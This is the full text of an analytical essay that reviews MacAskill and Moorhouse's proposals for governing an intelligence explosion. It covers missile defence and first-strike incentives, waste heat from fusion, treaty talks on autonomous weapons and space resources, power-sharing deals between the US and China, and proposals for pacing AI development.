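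At that ratio, a major power can overwhelm the defence by building more missiles. Lamb and Grego (2026), in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, see no prospect of stopping a major Russian or Chinese attack in the foreseeable future. They write that the United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defence over about seven decades without demonstrating that any system can intercept even one long-range missile under the conditions of a nuclear attack.

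An intelligence explosion could overturn this conclusion if one country pulled far enough ahead. In the toy model of accelerating growth described earlier, the leader's output eventually reaches about 150 times the follower's. A country with such a lead could afford to outspend its rival 86 to one, especially if it also had most of the world's launch capacity. If both countries grew at the same pace, the attacker would keep its cost advantage.

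A defence might also provoke an attack even if it worked poorly. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* quotes the budget office's warning that the strategic effects "hinge on an adversary's perception of the defense's capability". Russia and China have shown no public sign of preparing to strike first because of Golden Dome. They have safer options, such as decoys, larger salvos and new kinds of missile, and years to develop them, since the programme runs until 2035. If AI allowed a country to build an effective shield in a few months, a frightened rival would have far fewer alternatives to attacking.

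### Fear of falling behind

A shift in power could create a similar temptation even without missile defence. The political scientist Graham Allison popularised the term "Thucydides' Trap" for the danger that a leading power will go to war to stop a rising one from overtaking it. Thucydides blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on Sparta's fear of Athens' growing power. Allison examined 16 cases from the past 500 years in which a rising power challenged a ruling one, and counted 12 that ended in war.

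Critics question both the original example and the pattern. The historian Donald Kagan argued that Athenian power was not growing in the years before the war. The political scientist Michael Beckley argues that the most dangerous countries are often rising powers whose growth has begun to slow, because they see their opportunity disappearing. Sixteen cases are also too few to give a reliable rate, especially since historians disagree about which belong on the list. All 12 wars began before nuclear weapons existed.

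MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that war could follow if China began to overtake the United States, but also if the United States pulled so far ahead that China felt it had to act. In the second case the weaker country attacks, the reverse of Allison's pattern. In both cases, a government that expects to be much weaker soon, and does not trust its rival to treat it well afterwards, may prefer to fight now. This reasoning does not depend on Allison's rate being right.

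Faster growth strengthens the case for striking first because the balance of power can shift within months. The threat of nuclear retaliation weakens it, since even a government facing decline has more to lose from a nuclear war. A missile defence that made retaliation doubtful would remove much of this restraint, making rapid shifts in power more dangerous. A credible promise to share power would reduce the fear of decline.

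### Heat from peaceful industry

Growth could cause a catastrophe even if nobody went to war. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine fusion plants that produce half as much power as the sunlight falling on Earth. Nearly all of that energy would end up as heat, and Earth would warm until it radiated the extra heat into space. The balance is

σ × T⁴ = S × (1 − a) ÷ 4 + F

where T is the temperature at which Earth radiates, S is the intensity of sunlight (1,361 watts per square metre), a is the share of sunlight that Earth reflects (about 0.3), F is the added heat per square metre and σ is a physical constant. Without the added heat, T is about 255 kelvin.

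The paper gives a warming of around 25 degrees. The equation gives 27 degrees if the fusion plants produce half as much power as Earth absorbs from the Sun, and 37 if they produce half the power of all the sunlight that reaches Earth, which is what the paper's wording implies. The paper's description of "tens of degrees" is right in either case, though the equation leaves out further changes such as melting ice.

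This would take between 3,000 and 4,400 times humanity's present energy use, or about 12 doublings. If energy use doubled every two and a half years, as the self-reproducing factories described earlier would, it would reach that level in about 30 years. Even a sixtyfold rise would add about 0.6 degrees. Solar panels on the ground would cause much less warming than fusion, because most of the sunlight they catch would have heated Earth anyway. Moving heavy industry into space would avoid the problem, which gives countries another reason to expand there.

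### Building defences first

MacAskill and Moorhouse want protective technology to arrive before the weapons it guards against. For pathogens, they recommend installing far-UVC lamps indoors, stockpiling advanced protective equipment and building systems to detect and track new diseases. Far-UVC is ultraviolet light that can inactivate airborne germs and appears to be much safer for people than conventional germicidal ultraviolet. These measures do not require predicting which pathogen will appear, and they would reduce ordinary illness even without an intelligence explosion.

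However, "defence first" is not a safe rule for every technology. A missile shield can make its owner more willing to attack by protecting it from retaliation, whereas a lamp that cleans the air in Beijing does not make anyone in Washington less safe. Even protection against disease could encourage an attack if only one country had it, because its government would have less to fear from releasing a pathogen. Sharing biological defences widely would reduce that danger. MacAskill and Moorhouse do not discuss which defences countries should share and which they should limit.

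Their chapter on preparation has separate programmes for digital minds and space, but none for weapons. This is odd, because they list highly destructive technologies among the problems that may arrive before superintelligence can help. They do note that people who take an intelligence explosion seriously already pay more attention to bioweapons than to most of the other challenges. Some of their general proposals would also help, including mandatory tests for dangerous capabilities before companies release AI models, and limits on access to knowledge about designing bioweapons.

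MacAskill and Moorhouse also see an opportunity that could soon close, because governments are now setting norms for autonomous weapons. They think these norms could affect the size of the drone armies countries later build. The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes a Peruvian diplomat's proposal for 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, leading to a draft treaty text. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for a related resolution.

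At the November conference in Geneva, the 128 member states could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban, as Ziegler reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). They gave experts two years to draft rules and left open whether these would be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to their opposition.

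Setting a deadline for a text is progress after 13 years of discussion, but if technology advanced ten times faster, it would advance as much during the two years of drafting as it now does in 20. Binding rules would also do little to stop extremists from adapting drones sold in shops. The rules could do more against a force of billions of drones, which would need factories on a scale that governments could watch for and restrict.

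## Rules for space and agreements between powers

Governments are slow to agree on rules even for technology they already have, as the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons show. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want rules for things nobody has built yet, such as large-scale industry in space and probes to other stars. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they suggest that states could ban the ownership or use of off-world resources, require UN approval before anyone claims them, or set a norm against grabbing them.

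Although a rule would not physically stop a country determined to break it, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that it would make other countries more likely to intervene while they could. A clear rule would also give rivals an agreed point at which to act.

### Limits that take effect later

Governments may accept a restriction more easily if they don't have to give anything up today. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore propose if-then agreements, which bind the parties only once a stated condition holds. They suggest that the condition could be the start of an intelligence explosion or the space economy growing to 1% of the size of Earth's.

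The 1% condition is closer to being met than it sounds. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* values the private space industry at just over $300 billion and government space budgets at about $70 billion, which together are about 0.3% of world output. But much of that money pays for services people use on Earth, such as satellite television, so an agreement would have to define what counts toward the 1%.

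It would also have to work quickly. A space economy 1% the size of Earth's would catch up in fewer than seven doublings. If it doubled every two and a half years relative to Earth's, that would take about 17 years. If it doubled every month, as one critic imagined for a space colony, that would take less than seven months.

MacAskill and Moorhouse want missions beyond the Solar System to require broad international consent. They think negotiators might add this to a new treaty without much resistance, because hardly anyone in space law is working on the issue. 80,000 Hours adds that governments care little about gains in the distant future, so giving them up would be an easy way to show goodwill. Toby Ord has suggested allowing missions only if inspectors verify that they are scientific. Verification could be difficult, because a probe able to start a settlement might need a payload of only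 about ten grams.

### What the Outer Space Treaty leaves open

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming sovereignty over outer space or celestial bodies, whether by declaration, occupation or use. It leaves all states free to explore and use space, but does not specify who owns material extracted there.

The US Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015 lets American citizens and companies own, use and sell what they extract from asteroids, the Moon and other bodies, but disclaims any sovereignty over the bodies themselves. The Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles that more than 40 countries have signed since 2020, likewise hold that extraction does not in itself amount to a territorial claim. The reasoning resembles the law of fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch but not the water. The distinction between owning resources and owning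 the body they come from works for a load of lunar soil, but a company that used up a whole asteroid would in effect have owned it.

A country might use a swarm of solar collectors to capture most of the Sun's output without claiming any territory. States keep jurisdiction over the objects they launch, and the treaty doesn't limit how many they may put into orbit around the Sun. Others could object that the country had left them nothing to use, but no court has ruled on such a case. A rule MacAskill gives as an example would fill this gap by barring any single country or company, for the rest of this century, from harnessing most of the Sun's output or claiming most of the stars and galaxies within reach.

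Stricter rules have failed before. The 1979 Moon Agreement set fairly demanding rules on natural resources, and none of the biggest space powers joined it.

### The agreements expected by 2027

MacAskill and Moorhouse considered space law urgent because they expected major new agreements by around 2027. They based this expectation mostly on private correspondence with senior international civil servants, and cited a UN paper about UNISPACE IV, a proposed fourth UN conference on space.

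That conference is in doubt. *UNISPACE IV negotiating document vers. 08.05 final*, a draft by the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA), suggests a meeting of up to ten days in July 2027, with space resources among the topics. The UN space committee was already postponing a decision over funding in mid-2025, according to UNOOSA's *UNISPACE IV Draft Report Language as of 30 June 2025* (2025), and it failed to agree again in June 2026. In the United Nations' transcript *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, 69th session, 858th meeting* (2026), the chair proposes settling the matter between sessions by a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless a member objects before a deadline. The result would go to the General Assembly.

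The committee has 110 members and decides everything by consensus. *COPUOS at a turning point* (Martinez, 2026) describes a dispute over whether documents may use the term "developing countries", which the United States rejects and China wants to keep. The committee could not adopt a report of its June session, which left it without an agreed agenda or schedule for 2027. Austria had offered a large contribution as host of the conference, but other states would still have to cover a shortfall.

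Separate talks on space resources have made more progress. In April 2026 their chair said the working group would circulate a full draft by early September and aim for consensus by 2027, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*. However, the group is drafting recommended principles, not a treaty. The Open Lunar Foundation's *UNCOPUOS Legal Subcommittee 2025 Updates* (2025) lists disagreements over how to share benefits, what role private companies should have and how to license them. In Freeland and Ahmed's *Updated Initial draft set of recommended principles WG SRA*, the group's leaders marked in blue the additions that members had not yet discussed in detail.

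A major space treaty in 2027 therefore looks very unlikely, though non-binding principles on resources remain possible. The delay gives people more time to influence the rules, but national laws and the first miners could set precedents in the meantime.

### Rules that expire

MacAskill had already become less hopeful by August 2025. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, he repeats most of the space proposals but replaces UN approval with "multilateral" approval, which a smaller group of countries could give. He lists the Artemis Accords as one possible model and notes that decisions by the United States alone could set precedents. He thinks the world probably won't choose to delay seizing space resources, and that a reasonably likely default is "seizers keepers", in which the first country or company to take resources keeps them indefinitely.

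He also admits that he does not know what a good allocation would be, including whether everyone should get an equal share, whether digital people should count, and how many star systems people should leave untouched. He therefore recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless the parties renew them.

MacAskill's precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its members started with interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. He argues that the temporary start helped persuade other countries to join a project led by the United States. The United States lost its majority of the votes in the renegotiation. But it had a reason to keep its partners satisfied, because a worldwide telephone network needs ground stations in other countries, whereas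 a country with automated factories in space might not need partners.

An expiry date set in years may also come too late during a technology explosion, when a 20-year law could last through two centuries' worth of progress. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after the world's computers have done a certain amount of computation. He warns that countries might waste huge resources competing for influence before each renewal. If a ban lapses without a replacement, the default is again that whoever seizes resources keeps them, so a country that is ready to expand gains by blocking renewal.

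### Whether space governance is worth the effort

80,000 Hours raises several objections to working on space governance. Later events may undo the effects of anything governments agree now, political forces may leave outsiders little influence over negotiations, and early rules may be worse than rules written later. An online critic went further, telling Moorhouse that the field has produced few treaties and that a great power with a decisive advantage would ignore them anyway.

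Moorhouse largely agreed. He said the main case for the work does not depend on binding treaties, because nobody should expect them to hold. He pointed instead to policies that do not require treaties, and to nearer questions such as orbital data centres and using satellites to keep the peace. He also said space governance should not become effective altruism's next big cause.

This is considerably less optimistic about a new treaty than *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. The argument that clear law helps other countries intervene still applies, because the law only has to hold until one country is too strong to stop. But negotiators who need the consent of 110 states tend to produce vague texts.

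### Two routes to a world government

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe two ways that rapid growth could also produce an authority able to enforce rules on everyone. A country or coalition could become much more powerful than the rest of the world combined and so govern it in practice. Or the major powers could agree to stronger global institutions to manage rapid change and avoid racing one another.

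In both cases the result could be very hard to undo. Governments on Earth have fallen because rivals defeated them or because their own soldiers and officials stopped obeying. A world government would have no rival states. If AI ran its army and administration, the government could store a copy of a perfectly loyal system and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies. Its constitution might then last for an extremely long time, along with any mistakes in it.

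MacAskill thinks whoever controls superintelligence might gradually become something like a world government. He would therefore prefer it to be built by several countries together, even if only the United States and a few allies, or by one country with power widely spread inside it. He also notes that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan control essential parts of chip production, and could use this early in an intelligence explosion to bargain for a share of power. Their influence would fade once the leader could make everything itself.

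### A deal before anyone knows who will win

Rivals have the most reason to share power behind a "veil of ignorance", when they don't yet know how they will fare under the rules they choose. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could promise now that whichever wins the race to superintelligence will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They argue that a guaranteed 20% of power and resources is worth more than a 20% chance of all of them.

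That depends on how much each extra share is worth. If value is proportional to the share, both options are worth 0.2 and the result is a tie. If value is the square root of the share, which means that each addition matters less than the one before, the guarantee wins easily:

√0.2 ≈ 0.45, against 0.2 × √1 = 0.2

Under this assumption, a country with a 20% chance of winning would accept any guaranteed share above 4%, since √0.04 = 0.2. A rival with an 80% chance would accept anything above 64%. That leaves 32% of the total to bargain over. A deal is possible even if both sides are somewhat overconfident. If one side believed it had a 90% chance and the other believed it had a 40% chance, they would demand 81% and 16%, which add up to 97%. If value were proportional to share, they would demand 130% between them, and no deal would be possible.

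The stronger side gains much less. A guaranteed 80% is worth 0.89 to it, compared with 0.8 for the gamble, so MacAskill and Moorhouse's phrase "much more desirable" is too strong for these numbers. They could reply that people are usually more cautious about their own wealth than the square root implies. But leaders who want to spread an ideology across the stars may value every additional star equally, and leaders who want supremacy may value the last few percent most. Even these leaders might accept a guaranteed share if racing is dangerous. With a 10% chance that the race ends in disaster for both sides, the 20% gamble is worth 0.18 under proportional value, less than the 0.2 from a guaranteed 20%.

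A harder problem is that the winner might break its promise. Once it has superintelligence, it no longer faces a gamble and can choose to keep everything, and the loser may have no way to punish it. Knowing this, the weaker side will discount the promise from the start. On the square-root assumption, a country that gives up a 20% chance of winning in return for a promised 20% share must believe the promise has at least a 45% chance of being kept, because 0.45 × 0.45 ≈ 0.2. On the proportional assumption, it would have to be certain.

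MacAskill and Moorhouse hope AI could make such promises credible. Two countries might build automated armies that verifiably cannot break a treaty, or hand enforcement to a jointly trusted "treaty bot". AI negotiators could look at each side's secrets, report only the agreed deal and forget the rest. All this requires AI that reliably follows its published instructions, and inspectors who can confirm that it does. The inspectors would also have to make sure that neither side was building a second army outside the agreement. The tools must be ready before the race has a clear winner, but the AI they rely on may not be ready by then. An unbreakable treaty would also bind both countries even if both came to regret it, so it would need an expiry date.

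### Slowing the explosion

A slower intelligence explosion would leave more time for these negotiations. Besides mandatory testing, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a country with a large lead could use that lead to go slowly at the most dangerous stage. MacAskill adds that the country could keep people involved in AI research and avoid pooling its companies' chips, since pooling them would quickly triple the computing power available for the largest training runs.

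Two rival countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by speeding up, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither sped up. MacAskill is still somewhat hopeful, because political leaders have much to lose from an economy that doubles every six months, and spies would probably discover cheating. The two countries would face the same choice repeatedly, and each could respond to cheating by speeding up as well. This works only if a single round of cheating cannot decide the contest, which is least certain when software is improving fastest. Limits on new power stations or chip factories look more practical, because these take time to build and are hard to hide. An agreement not to seize space resources would also lower the eventual ceiling on industrial growth about a billionfold.

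If AI progress is gradual, no single advance may seem alarming enough to act on. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore propose agreeing in advance on a trigger point that marks the start of the intelligence explosion, such as AI having automated 50% of machine-learning researchers' work.

Anthropic's policy contains a similar threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, the company said that it had met this threshold. It based this judgement on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. Acting on expectations gives more warning than waiting for half the work to be automated. However, the company set and judged this threshold itself, while MacAskill and Moorhouse want one that people agree on beforehand.

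Measuring the 50% would be difficult too. Suppose AI does part of a researcher's work instantly and the rest takes as long as before. METR's estimate, a doubled pace with about 80% of the acceleration due to AI, would then mean that AI had taken over about 44% of the work. Applying the same 80% to METR's full range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace gives anything from 7% to 60%, so governments could argue for months about whether the trigger had been reached.

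Some AI company employees also want to slow down. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 of them asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. MacAskill and Moorhouse had suggested a more forceful step, that researchers refuse to work for companies or governments that crossed certain lines. They warned that researchers would lose most of this influence once AI could do their jobs.

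Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside companies and let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If research were moving ten times faster than before, that wait would delay at most what used to be 20 to 30 months of progress. Amodei opposes a general pause, but announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that this delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days.

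Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests. The charge has some merit, because a large company can absorb the cost of assessments and inspections more easily than a new competitor can. The waiting period is harder to explain this way, since it would most hold back whichever company had the strongest model. A law that bound only American companies would also help foreign rivals catch up, which is why MacAskill and Moorhouse think such regulation would probably need international agreement.
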